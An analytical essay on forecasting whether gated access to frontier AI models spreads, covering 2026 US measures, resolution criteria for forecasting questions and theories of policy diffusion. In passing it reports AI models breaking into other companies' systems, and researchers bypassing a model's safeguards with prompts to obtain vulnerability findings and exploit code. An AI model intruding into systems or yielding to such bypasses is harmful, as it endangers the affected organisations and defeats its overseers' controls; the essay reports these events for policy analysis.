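# Forecasting whether gated access to frontier AI spreads across regulators and countries

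## What gated access is and how the US government came to use it

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build general-purpose AI models and sell access to them through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Customers can use most of these models once they open an account and accept the terms. In 2026 this began to change for the newest frontier models, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their time. OpenAI and Anthropic reserved some capabilities for customers they had vetted, and in June the US government intervened in when and to whom both companies could offer their latest models. This section describes the practice as a basis for forecasting whether other authorities will adopt it.

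Gated access is any arrangement in which people can use a model, or one of its capabilities, only after a check. A *user gate* is a check on the customer. The developer confirms an identity or consults a list of approved organisations, and lets in only some customers. A *release gate* is a check on the model, which the developer may offer widely only once it has passed named tests or carries named safeguards. One model can face both, because a developer waiting to release a model widely may let trusted partners (organisations approved to use it before or beyond its general release) start early.

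Government testing of a model before its release is neither kind of gate if no customer's access depends on the result. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive major new models before and after their public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). NIST could study the models, but customers did not have to wait for its findings. In May 2026, officials were arguing over whether government testing should go further. The White House was considering a formal role in vetting all new models before they reached the market, while some officials wanted the government to have first access without blocking any release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), which relayed reporting by the New York Times.

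### How a user gate works

Computer security shows why a developer would want a user gate. A request to write working attack code for a known software flaw may come from an engineer testing whether a repair works or from a thief, and both may use the same words. A filter that reads only the words must refuse both or help both, so the developer checks who is asking.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a gate of this kind with three levels. Everyone starts at the default level, where classifiers (automated filters that screen requests and answers) block much of the riskier security work. For the second level, a person or organisation applies to a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI vets applicants and loosens the classifiers for those it approves, so that GPT-5.5 will help them analyse malware, search for vulnerabilities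 or check patches. The third level is a separate version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI began offering in May 2026 as a limited preview to defenders of critical infrastructure. It is meant for jobs such as penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system with its owner's permission, and it comes with stronger verification and tighter account controls.

OpenAI illustrated the levels with a known flaw in a web programming framework. When a user requested code to exploit it, the default GPT-5.5 refused and offered harmless substitutes such as a version scanner. With Trusted Access, the same model wrote the exploit and a guide to it but refused to run it against a live address. GPT-5.5-Cyber carried out the attack on a test service. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5. Vetted users get fewer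 refusals, but under Trusted Access the safeguards still block credential theft, the deployment of malware and attacks on third parties' systems.

Since 1 June 2026, approved individual members who use the most permissive models have had to turn on OpenAI's Advanced Account Security. Organisations can instead attest that their single sign-on resists phishing. These requirements protect against stolen logins, which would give a thief the vetted defender's permissions.

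In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gated an entire model. Roughly 50 partners had access to Claude Mythos Preview, which is adept at finding software flaws, and used it to scan their own code. By 2 June they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. That day Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare operators (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It chose organisations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new organisation also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it received the model.

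Anthropic limited access to a list of partners because neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. It regarded this as a temporary stage, since it expected hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers to need such tools. A week later it released one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, went to the general public on 9 June, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Until then, developers had decided who got access by their own criteria.

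### June 2026: the order, the directive and the preview

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on the day that Anthropic expanded Glasswing. Its part on model releases gave a group of agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The director of the National Security Agency would use the benchmark to determine which models are "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with the government to select the trusted partners who would get it early.

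The 30 days in the order run up to a model's release to "other trusted partners", though press accounts often say they run up to its public release. Public release comes later, so the public might wait well over a month from the start of the review. That section of the order attaches no consequence to what the reviewers find, so on paper access is restricted by the list of partners rather than by the review.

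Under its final clause, the section does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause does not remove any power that an agency already holds under other law, and the order's general provisions leave those powers intact.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export control directive that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban applied both in the United States and abroad, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The directive gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. A directive written to gate access by nationality was therefore,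 in effect, a recall. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called it the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

The government had acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards with prompts that led it to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic answered that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic was an interested party, but at least one outside expert supported it. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported that Alex Stamos, a Stanford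 security expert who had reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research, said almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the action. The government has the stronger case if it held evidence that it did not share. Either way, no one outside the government could tell from the directive how serious a flaw must be before it acts.

The government lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June it approved Mythos 5 for more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flagged more harmless coding requests. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards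 and Innovation had also tested the classifier by then.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out the terms in a letter seen by Reuters and summarised in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, to report malicious activity to the government, and to cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable "and future models". The department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company fell short. Anthropic separately promised to give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to commit staff and computing power to joint research. The measure began as a nationality rule but ended as a release gate, with the model going back on sale after Anthropic had changed the safeguards and accepted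 continuing obligations.

OpenAI faced a milder form of the same restriction. It had planned an open launch of its GPT-5.6 models, but on 26 June it announced in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that, at the government's request, it would start with a small group of trusted partners whose participation it had shared with the government. About 20 customers had approval at first. According to a CNN report carried by KEYT, which cited The Information, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI publicly objected to making this kind of process the long-term default because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them. It complied because it thought doing so was the surest path to a broad release, which followed on 9 July. Ordinary customers waited thirteen days, and the government published no directive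 requiring the delay.

### Gold Eagle, the unpublished framework and the Accord

In July the White House (2026) launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that the June order had called for, with the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of War as its main agencies. It described Gold Eagle's work as collecting reports of software vulnerabilities, coordinating the scans that verify them and speeding up repairs. None of these tasks restricts who can use a model, but CNBC reported that week that Gold Eagle would also put the White House in charge of approving which companies could use new models. Glasswing and Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent, would then need government consent for their partner lists. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* repeated the report, which relied on two unnamed people. The report is plausible, since the June order already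 provided for the government to help select trusted partners and the GPT-5.6 preview had worked in much the same way, but the White House disputed it.

The framework itself was due on 1 August. Administration officials went through it with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and smaller companies on 4 August and had no plans to publish it. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, could not establish that day whether the text was final. Two days later Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting had agreed to the arrangement, and later accounts treat it as finished. What the public knows of its contents comes from people who attended or received briefings. According to them, as Axios' *Scoop* set out:

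- A covered frontier model is a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, though neither of those terms has a clear definition.
- The framework leaves out open models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, and it does not restrict them after release.
- During the 30-day review the developer stores the model in a high-security environment, limits its own employees' access and logs who uses it.
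- Various officials conduct the review, with no single office in charge.

Excluding open models makes practical sense because nobody can gate access to a model once people hold copies of it. The missing definitions are harder to defend. Without them, a developer cannot tell whether its next model falls under the review, and a company that wants early access cannot tell how to qualify. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described this uncertainty about the trusted partner programme. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed among the unknowns whether it would prevent developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

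By then the administration had also obtained a public pledge. On 29 September Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the later commitments list as SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page text followed disclosures that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into other companies' systems. The signatories accepted "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and Trump called the pact "morally binding" (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It also refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. In early December the companies attached dates to the pledges (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December 2026 each is to form an internal team that monitors model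 safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to aim for a board committee meeting on compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing.

The Accord is not gated access, because it doesn't limit customers' access or make releases wait for an auditor's verdict. It could become a release gate if a later rule required a clean audit before launch.

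### Voluntary review or licensing in practice

According to a White House official cited by Quartz (2026) in July, the administration does not approve private companies' AI releases, and labs deal with the government voluntarily. Read at face value, the June order supports this account. The Congressional Research Service also described the review as stopping short of licensing. It noted that the scheme would have gaps if major developers declined to take part, a weakness that a true licensing system does not have.

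Lutnick described events differently. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that, on the day the controls were lifted, the secretary wrote that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Critics build on such statements. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that the administration was deciding company by company who gets the newest model, with "No law. No process. No oversight." Adam Conner makes the fullest version of the argument in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He also wrote the October article on the framework's open questions, so the two pieces are one critic's view, from a progressive think tank. Conner concedes that no single step created a licensing regime, but argues that the steps together amount to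 one because every developer watched what happened to Anthropic and can work out what might happen if it refused.

The two readings differ on what happens to a developer that refuses. Bove, citing Politico, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to pull Fable off the market voluntarily. If those requests came before 12 June, the export directive looks like a penalty for refusing, and "voluntary" means little. If they did not, the directive, which was issued under an older power and withdrawn after eighteen days, may have been a one-off response to a reported flaw. The public record does not establish whether the requests came first.

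Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 all reached customers later, or reached fewer of them, because of what the government ordered or requested. That is gated access by the definitions above, whatever the administration calls it. It is much less certain that a standing release gate now exists for every covered model, because that depends on a document the administration has not made public and on how officials apply it. A forecaster can treat the June gates as fact, but a permanent regime is probable at most.

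Policy diffusion is the process by which one government's adoption of a policy changes the chance that others adopt it. The idea also applies to agencies within a government, public purchasers and insurers. A botched policy may make others less likely to adopt it. Two governments can also adopt the same policy without influencing each other, as when each restricts the same model for its own reasons after a common shock such as a hacking incident, so adoption in several places does not by itself show diffusion. Researchers usually identify four mechanisms of diffusion: learning from results elsewhere, competition for business or advantage, coercion by a stronger actor, and emulation of respected peers.

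## Writing the question so that it can be answered

The question "will gated access spread?" is too loose to settle. One forecaster could answer yes as soon as a European minister praised the American arrangement, while another held out for a law with fines attached. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's clairvoyance test catches such questions: someone who could see the future should be able to tell definitively whether the event happened. For topics that fail the test, Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, the guide for authors on a large public forecasting platform, recommends asking several specific questions instead. For allied governments, one such question is:

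> By 31 December 2027, will at least two of the six other G7 governments have a rule or written agreement in force that makes the use of at least one frontier model conditional on user vetting or named safeguards?

The six countries are Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan. People could argue over nearly every phrase in the question, so the question writer has to decide what counts as adoption, which governments could adopt, when the period ends, which source determines the outcome and how to treat secret arrangements. These are judgments, and each one changes the probability.

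### What counts as adoption

*Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, by the forecasting software company FutureSearch, uses the example of whether the robotaxi firm Waymo will expand to London. Expansion could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, and these come months apart. Government policies also arrive in successive stages.

| Rung | What has happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
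| 1. Statement | An official publicly backs the restriction | A minister says only vetted companies should have the strongest hacking models |
| 2. Written guidance | A public body publishes advice that nobody has to follow | A cyber agency advises power companies to choose suppliers that vet their users |
| 3. Binding rule or contract term | Under a law, order or signed agreement, whoever fails the check goes without the model | Power companies may use the model only with a regulator's approval |
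| 4. Enforcement | The authority has refused, fined or cut off someone under the rule | The regulator fines a company that used the model without approval |

The G7 question is set at the third rung. Ministers can make statements easily, so a question set at the first rung would mostly track speeches. The second rung is also too low, because advice that anyone may ignore does not restrict access. The fourth rung is too strict, because a restriction that everyone obeys produces no enforcement, as happened when Anthropic obeyed the June directive.

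Whether a measure reaches the third rung depends on what it does, not what it is called. Metaculus tells its moderators to avoid questions that depend on someone saying particular words, because people under pressure choose vague words. American officials have already contradicted one another over whether the government "approves" releases. It is safer to ask whether a user who fails the check cannot get the model, or whether a model without the safeguard stays off the market. A memorandum with no legal force can meet that test, but a statute that only requires developers to report incidents cannot.

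Some of the terms need fine print:

- *Vetting* means a check on a user's identity, employer or purpose, made for security reasons. Without that limit, a law that made chatbots verify their users' ages would count as adoption.
- *Named safeguards* are specific, such as a filter for hacking requests or a test by a particular institute. The EU's AI Act already places broad duties to assess and reduce risks on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Those duties alone do not count.
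- *Some frontier model* means that the measure covers the most capable model, or one of its capabilities, that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had released to anyone when the measure took effect.

The US government got OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 with a request alone. If a Japanese minister did the same by phone, Japan would have a gate in practice, but it would not count under this bar. A companion question can cover such cases: will a frontier developer publicly say that it delayed or restricted a model in one of the six countries because that government asked?

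### Which governments could adopt

The denominator of any adoption rate is the *at-risk set*, the bodies that could adopt a policy and have not yet done so. If one of six governments adopts within a year, the rate is one in six when all six could have acted, but one in two when only two could. Including governments that could not have acted makes the estimated rate too low for those that could.

To impose a release gate, a government needs power over the developer. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reports in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the most advanced models mostly come from firms headquartered in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction. The committee also found that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI, and that its AI Security Institute, which tests models, relies on developers' voluntary cooperation.

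A country without a frontier developer could still forbid sales in its own market until a model passed a test, but the developer might then stay away. The British business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, made this argument to the BBC on 6 December while defending his government's refusal to legislate. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports his view that no country could pass an AI law alone and that such a law could cut Britain off from the newest models. *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (Business Quarter, 2026) adds that he pointed to the concentration of frontier development in the United States and China. The argument is weaker for the EU, because a developer that left would give up a much larger market.

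For release gates, the EU belongs in the at-risk set and Britain is a borderline case. In October the British government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it powers over AI companies anywhere in the world, including broad discretion to inspect them and test their platforms, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). But to run a release gate, a minister would need the power to restrict or halt a model's deployment, which the committee's list of gaps in British law separates from the power to examine models. A workable rule is that a government enters the set when it hosts a frontier developer or has the legal power to keep a model off its market.

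A government needs much less to set up a user gate, because any government can tell its own banks, ministries or power companies which models they may use and on what terms. It can also accept conditions set by a supplier or the supplier's government. Days after the June directive, G7 representatives discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, and a diplomatic source said these could be countries or companies, according to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. In August, Axios reported that it was still unclear whether any foreign government would qualify under the American framework. All six governments could sign such an agreement, so all six belong in the set for user gates. The G7 question covers both kinds of gate and keeps six as its denominator, but most of the ways it could resolve Yes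 involve user gates.

### The deadline and the source

The word "by" is ambiguous, because it can mean at the end of a period or at any time before it. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* (Gil, 2021) describes a bet on whether a restaurant would regularly sell cultured meat by the end of 2021, in which the parties needed an arbiter partly for this reason. The ambiguity matters here because the American directive lasted only eighteen days. If Canada adopted a similar measure and withdrew it in the summer of 2027, the measure would count only under the second reading. The G7 question counts only measures in force at the end of 31 December 2027 (UTC), so a regulation that passes in December but applies from 2028 would not count.

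The period also needs a start date. Metaculus had to resolve a question about a new Facebook feature as ambiguous because Facebook had introduced the feature before the question opened, which the author didn't know. To avoid this, the G7 question counts only measures that take effect after 7 December 2026.

The choice of source can ruin an otherwise clear question. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) built a system that wrote 1,499 questions, and had an expert check the outcomes of 100. The expert annulled three, which had no valid answer because data were missing. A government shutdown had stopped one source, and the permitted sources for the other two never published what the questions needed. From this sample they estimated that about 4% of the system's questions would need annulment, against a historical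 rate of about 8% on Metaculus. Three cases are too few to show how often sources are to blame, but the risk is greater here because the sources are governments that may prefer to publish nothing. The G7 question therefore accepts official texts first, in national gazettes, the EU's Official Journal or government websites, and needs further rules for when there are none.

### Agreements that nobody publishes

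Gil recounts what happens without such rules. The exchange Tradesports sold a contract on whether North Korea would launch a missile, and named the US Department of Defense as the source that would confirm it. North Korea launched one, but the department would not comment, citing national security. Because the contract depended on the department's confirmation, Tradesports settled it as No.

For the G7 question, an unpublished arrangement counts if a government or company that is party to it confirms in writing that it exists and describes the condition on access, or if an established news organisation reports that it has seen the document and describes the condition. The partial release of Mythos 5 in June 2026 would count, because CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026) relied on a Commerce Department letter that Reuters had seen. The disputed July report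 that the White House would control the partner lists would not be enough, because its sources were unnamed.

The author should also allow time for agreements to be published before settling the question. Since September 2023, US agencies have generally had to report even some non-binding agreements to the State Department, which publishes them, according to GAO, the congressional audit office. The statute, available on GovInfo, requires publication at least once every 120 days. An agreement that became operative on 31 December 2027 should therefore appear by 29 April 2028, so 31 May is a reasonable day to settle the question.

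According to *Amendments to the Case-Zablocki Act Concerning Reporting and Publication of International Agreements*, however, the reporting duty excludes non-binding instruments made under the authorities of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. The National Security Agency, an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, already has a role under the June order. If it also signed the access agreements with allies, they could stay secret indefinitely. A contract between a foreign government and Anthropic would fall outside the law because the US government would not be a party to it.

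The question resolves No if no qualifying evidence has appeared by 31 May 2028. Metaculus warns that a heavy burden of proof biases a question towards No, but accepts this where there is a clear way to reach either answer. Resolving every rumoured agreement as ambiguous would be worse, because forecasters would not be scored on the secret cases. "Ambiguous" is better kept for direct conflicts, such as when one signatory confirms an agreement and the other denies it.

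Under this rule, a forecaster has to predict disclosure as well as adoption:

P(Yes) = P(enough governments adopt) × P(the evidence comes to light, given that they adopt)

If, for illustration, adoption has a 40% chance of happening and a 75% chance of being disclosed if it happens, the question has a 30% chance of resolving Yes. The forecast is therefore lower than the chance of adoption itself.

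### Hard cases in the G7 question

France, Germany and Italy belong to the EU, so one EU regulation could bind three of the six governments at once. Read literally, the question would then resolve Yes after a single decision, which would make it mainly a question about the EU rather than about whether separate governments follow one another. An EU measure therefore counts as one adoption, however many of the three it binds, and a national law that only implements it adds nothing. After an EU measure, a Yes still requires a second decision, either by the UK, Canada or Japan, or by an EU member that goes further on its own. Counting EU measures this way probably affects the forecast more than any other detail of the resolution rules.

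A government adopts gated access when it requires users to be vetted, or when it signs an agreement on who in its country may have access to the model. The agreement must cover users outside the body that signs it, because a ministry that buys vetted accounts for its own staff is only a customer. A company's own gate does not count, so foreign governments did not adopt gated access when water and power companies in their countries joined Anthropic's Project Glasswing. American export rules that restrict British users are American policy and do not count as adoption by Britain.

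The question also has to exclude pre-release testing. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), the Telegraph reported in October that the Trump administration had asked developers not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute before release and had then reversed itself. The reversal affects British testers but does not change any customer's access.

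### Questions for the other three venues

Each of the other venues needs its own question, because their at-risk sets and records differ. The deadline, the settlement date and the definitions of vetting and safeguards can stay the same.

- US regulators: by 31 December 2027, will at least one of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the Food and Drug Administration, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission have in force a published rule or order under which firms it oversees may use some frontier model only after vetting of users or with named safeguards?
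- Procurement: by 31 December 2027, will the General Services Administration or the Department of War have in force a standard contract clause under which agencies or contractors may use some frontier model only after vetting of users or with named safeguards?
- Insurance: by 31 December 2027, will at least one of the ten largest cyber insurers in the United States sell a policy under which cover for losses involving some frontier model depends on vetting of users or on named safeguards?

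The first list leaves out the Commerce Department, which has already used a gate and so can no longer become a first-time adopter. It also leaves out the states, which need a separate question because they would add fifty possible adopters. The procurement question covers standard clauses because agencies publish them, whereas the terms of a single contract may never become public.

The insurance question uses a broad definition of gated access. An insurer cannot stop a customer from using a model, but it can refuse to pay when something goes wrong, which may have much the same effect on a company that needs insurance. A private contract term counts in this question because the insurers are the adopters. The question's author can take the ten largest insurers from the annual ranking of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, and the policy wording from the forms that insurers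 file with state regulators. Insurers in the surplus lines market, which covers unusual risks, generally do not have to file their forms, so the author will miss some conditions there and the answer will be biased towards No.

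## The four ways policies spread, and how to tell them apart

After deciding what counts as adoption, a forecaster needs to consider why one government's gate would make another's more likely. Suppose Canada began vetting users of the strongest hacking models. If it acted because vetting had kept those models from criminals in the United States, other governments should follow as the evidence comes in. But if Canada acted because Washington had made access depend on vetting, the evidence would hardly matter, and the forecaster should watch what Washington asks of other countries.

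Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in the *Introduction* to a journal issue on the spread of free markets and democracy, contrast coercion, competition, learning and emulation with the null hypothesis that each government decides alone, according to its own conditions. Between 1980 and 2000, the share of countries that were democracies rose from under 30% to almost 60%. Privatisation and open capital markets grew along similar S-shaped curves, with a few early movers, then a rush, then a levelling off. Diffusion would produce such a curve, but so would many countries reaching the same stage of development at about the same time.

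Researchers built and tested these theories on treaties, taxes and smoking bans. What the theories imply for gated access is inference.

### Learning

A government learns when results elsewhere change its officials' beliefs about what a policy does. Economists model this as Bayesian updating, in which officials assign probabilities to several hypotheses and revise them with each new result. A minister who gives vetting a 30% chance of keeping attack tools from criminals might raise that to 50% after it works well for a year in another country, and then adopt it. Learning requires that the policy has produced results, that outsiders can see them, and that officials have the time and skill to judge them.

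Simmons and colleagues expect governments to wait for strong evidence where changing course is expensive. They also warn that governments learning from others can reach the wrong conclusion. Officials short of time look at the most conspicuous success, and if every country follows a few leaders and ignores its own information, they may all repeat the same mistake.

Governments that learn from others can be expected to adopt late, after the results are in, and to copy selectively. They also give some results more weight than others. Gilardi (2010), in *Who Learns from What in Policy Diffusion Processes?*, studied cuts to unemployment benefits in rich countries and found that right-wing governments tended to respond more to information about the electoral consequences of such reforms. Simmons and colleagues describe a similar bias in Lee and Strang's study of shrinking public sectors, where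 governments acted on evidence that downsizing helped the economy and heavily discounted evidence that larger public sectors did.

Governments can find evidence for and against gated access. The flaws that Anthropic's Glasswing partners found are evidence for user gates, and the June shutdown of Fable 5 is evidence against sudden release gates. Officials cannot easily observe the most important figure, the number of attacks a gate has prevented, and the American framework is unpublished, so foreign officials have little to study. Learning will therefore probably lead governments to adopt user gates before release gates, and few of either by the end of 2027, when the oldest large user gate will have run for under two years.

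### Competition

Governments compete through policy when a rule affects where companies invest or what customers buy. Simmons and colleagues also assume that the effect appears in the short to medium term, because governments have limited patience, and that governments know who their competitors are and what those competitors' rules do. If these conditions hold, countries should respond more to their direct rivals than to the largest power.

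The textbook case is deregulation. Countries with similarly strict rules can keep them until one country loosens its own, for whatever reason. The others then fear losing investment and follow. Investors only need to believe that the looser rules are better. The British business secretary made this kind of argument when he warned that a national AI law could cut Britain off from the newest models.

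But competition also spreads commitments that limit what a government can do. In a bilateral investment treaty, a government promises foreign investors legal protection against mistreatment. *Competing for Capital* (Elkins, Guzman and Simmons, 2008) traced the spread of these treaties from 1960 to 2000 and found that potential host countries were more likely to sign when their competitors had. Investors wanted the assurance, so a country without a treaty was at a disadvantage.

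The treaty study is also a model of how to separate mechanisms, because it ties each one to a different group of countries or a different fact. Simmons and colleagues, introducing an earlier version, describe the measures:

- For competition, the question was whether a country's main rivals for trade and investment had signed. This had the strongest effect.
- For coercion, it was whether the country drew on the resources of the International Monetary Fund. Such countries tended to be much more likely to sign.
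- For learning, it was whether signers were attracting more foreign investment at the time. In years when the link was strongest, more countries signed.
- For emulation, it was whether countries in the same region, or with the same language or colonial history, had signed. This had no detectable effect.

The evidence for coercion is the weakest. Countries that borrow from the IMF are often short of capital and might have wanted the treaties anyway. Simmons and colleagues say only that the pattern "may reflect a degree of pressure".

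Competition can discourage gates, as in a deregulation contest, or encourage them, as with investment treaties, depending on who cares about them. A government that delays a release puts its own companies at an immediate disadvantage, and they can see their foreign rivals using the model. That deters release gates, most of all in small markets. A gate could instead attract business if buyers wanted proof that criminals cannot use a supplier's strongest tools, though insurers and large purchasers are more likely to want this than ordinary customers. So competition probably slows the spread of government release gates, but it could help spread access conditions in contracts and insurance policies.

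### Coercion

Coercion requires a stronger actor that wants the policy adopted and has leverage, such as money, market access, force or control of information others need. Most theorists also assume that the weaker party would otherwise have refused. Simmons and colleagues say that to demonstrate coercion, a researcher must identify the stronger actor, show that it favours the policy and trace how it applied pressure. If coercion is the cause, the bodies that adopt the policy should be the ones that depend most on the stronger actor.

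The assumption of reluctance is hard to verify. Simmons and colleagues cite the political scientist James Vreeland, who argues that governments often accept loans from the International Monetary Fund because they want someone else to impose the conditions. Pressure can also be indirect. A large country acting alone may change the situation so much that others have little choice but to follow, as Mexico did when it opened its economy after the United States and Canada agreed on free trade.

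Scholars disagree about whether coercion counts as diffusion. Maggetti and Gilardi (2016), in *Problems (and solutions) in the measurement of policy diffusion mechanisms*, exclude it because they define diffusion as spread that no central actor coordinates. Gilardi and Wasserfallen (2019), in *The politics of policy diffusion*, include it as one of four mechanisms. A forecaster has to consider coercion either way, but it needs a different kind of forecast because one actor's decision can move many others at once.

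Coerced adoptions should come soon after a demand or an offer, and close together. Their texts should match on the points the stronger party cares about, and compliance may lapse when the pressure ends. The US government can influence who gets models that others want. If it offered early access only to countries that vet their own users, several near-identical agreements setting up user gates could follow within months. Nothing in the public record shows that it has attached such a condition.

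### Emulation

Emulators adopt a policy because respected peers have it or because experts consider it proper. Emulation is strongest when officials cannot tell which policy works. They then rely on theory and reputation, and look to countries that share their language, history or membership of an organisation.

The clearest sign is a government adopting a policy it cannot carry out. Simmons and colleagues cite research by Strang and Chang on International Labour Organization treaties that guarantee welfare rights. Many countries ratified the treaties, but welfare spending rose only in the developed ones. Poorer countries had ratified them without the money to carry them out.

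Emulation should therefore be quick and shallow, copying a policy's name and wording with little enforcement. On the ladder of adoption used for the G7 question, many emulators would stop at a minister's statement or written guidance, neither of which counts toward that question. A forecaster who expects emulation should raise the probability of speeches much more than the probability of binding rules.

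The pressure also grows as a policy spreads. Maggetti and Gilardi describe this as a shift in the burden of proof. Advocates have to justify a policy while it is new and radical, but once it is normal, opponents have to explain why their country should go without it. The United States is the only G7 country that has clearly used gates, so the burden is still on the advocates.

### Smoking bans in 675 cities

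In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, Shipan and Volden (2008) tested all four mechanisms on the same set of policies. They followed the 675 largest American cities from 1975 to 2000 and recorded when each first restricted smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants, and young people's access to cigarettes. In an average year, a city that had not yet adopted a given policy had about a 1.5% chance of doing so.

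They measured each mechanism separately, controlling for factors such as income, education, the presence of health workers and the strength of the tobacco lobby.

| Mechanism | What Shipan and Volden measured | Change in the odds that a city adopts in a given year |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Share of the state's population already living under such a law | 49% higher for each extra 10 percentage points |
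| Competition | Population of cities within 10 miles that had no such law, relative to the city's own | 33% lower for a rise of one standard deviation |
| Imitation (emulation) | Whether the nearest larger city had the law | About three times as high |
| Coercion | Whether the state had its own law | 26% lower |
| Coercion | Whether the state had forbidden or limited local laws | 94% lower |

These estimates overlap, because a city may learn from its larger neighbour as well as imitate it. When Shipan and Volden put all the measures into one model, the larger neighbour's effect fell from tripling the odds to raising them by about 58%. Learning accounted for most of the difference, so looking only at neighbours would have greatly overstated the role of imitation. The coercion effects barely changed.

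Timing also helped to separate the mechanisms. A city that only wants to resemble its neighbour should act at once or lose interest, while evidence and economic pressure last longer. When Shipan and Volden reran the model with measures from two years earlier, the imitation effect fell by nearly half and was barely distinguishable from zero, while the learning and competition effects fell by less than a quarter.

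City size mattered too. The larger neighbour's law raised the odds of adoption by 59% for a city of 50,000 people and by 34% for a city of 500,000, and the effect disappeared at about 1.2 million. Larger cities learned more, as each extra percentage point of the state's population under a similar law raised the odds by 4.7% in a city of 500,000 and by 3.2% in a city of 50,000. Fear of losing customers to neighbours without a ban deterred small cities, but not those with more than about 150,000 people. State laws restrained large and small cities alike.

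If regulators behave the same way, agencies with few AI specialists will copy a prominent gated-access policy soon or not at all, and well-staffed agencies will wait for results. The comparison is limited because cities had the legal power to ban smoking, and studies had shown that the bans worked. Many of the bodies that might adopt gated access lack the legal power to require it, and none has comparable studies.

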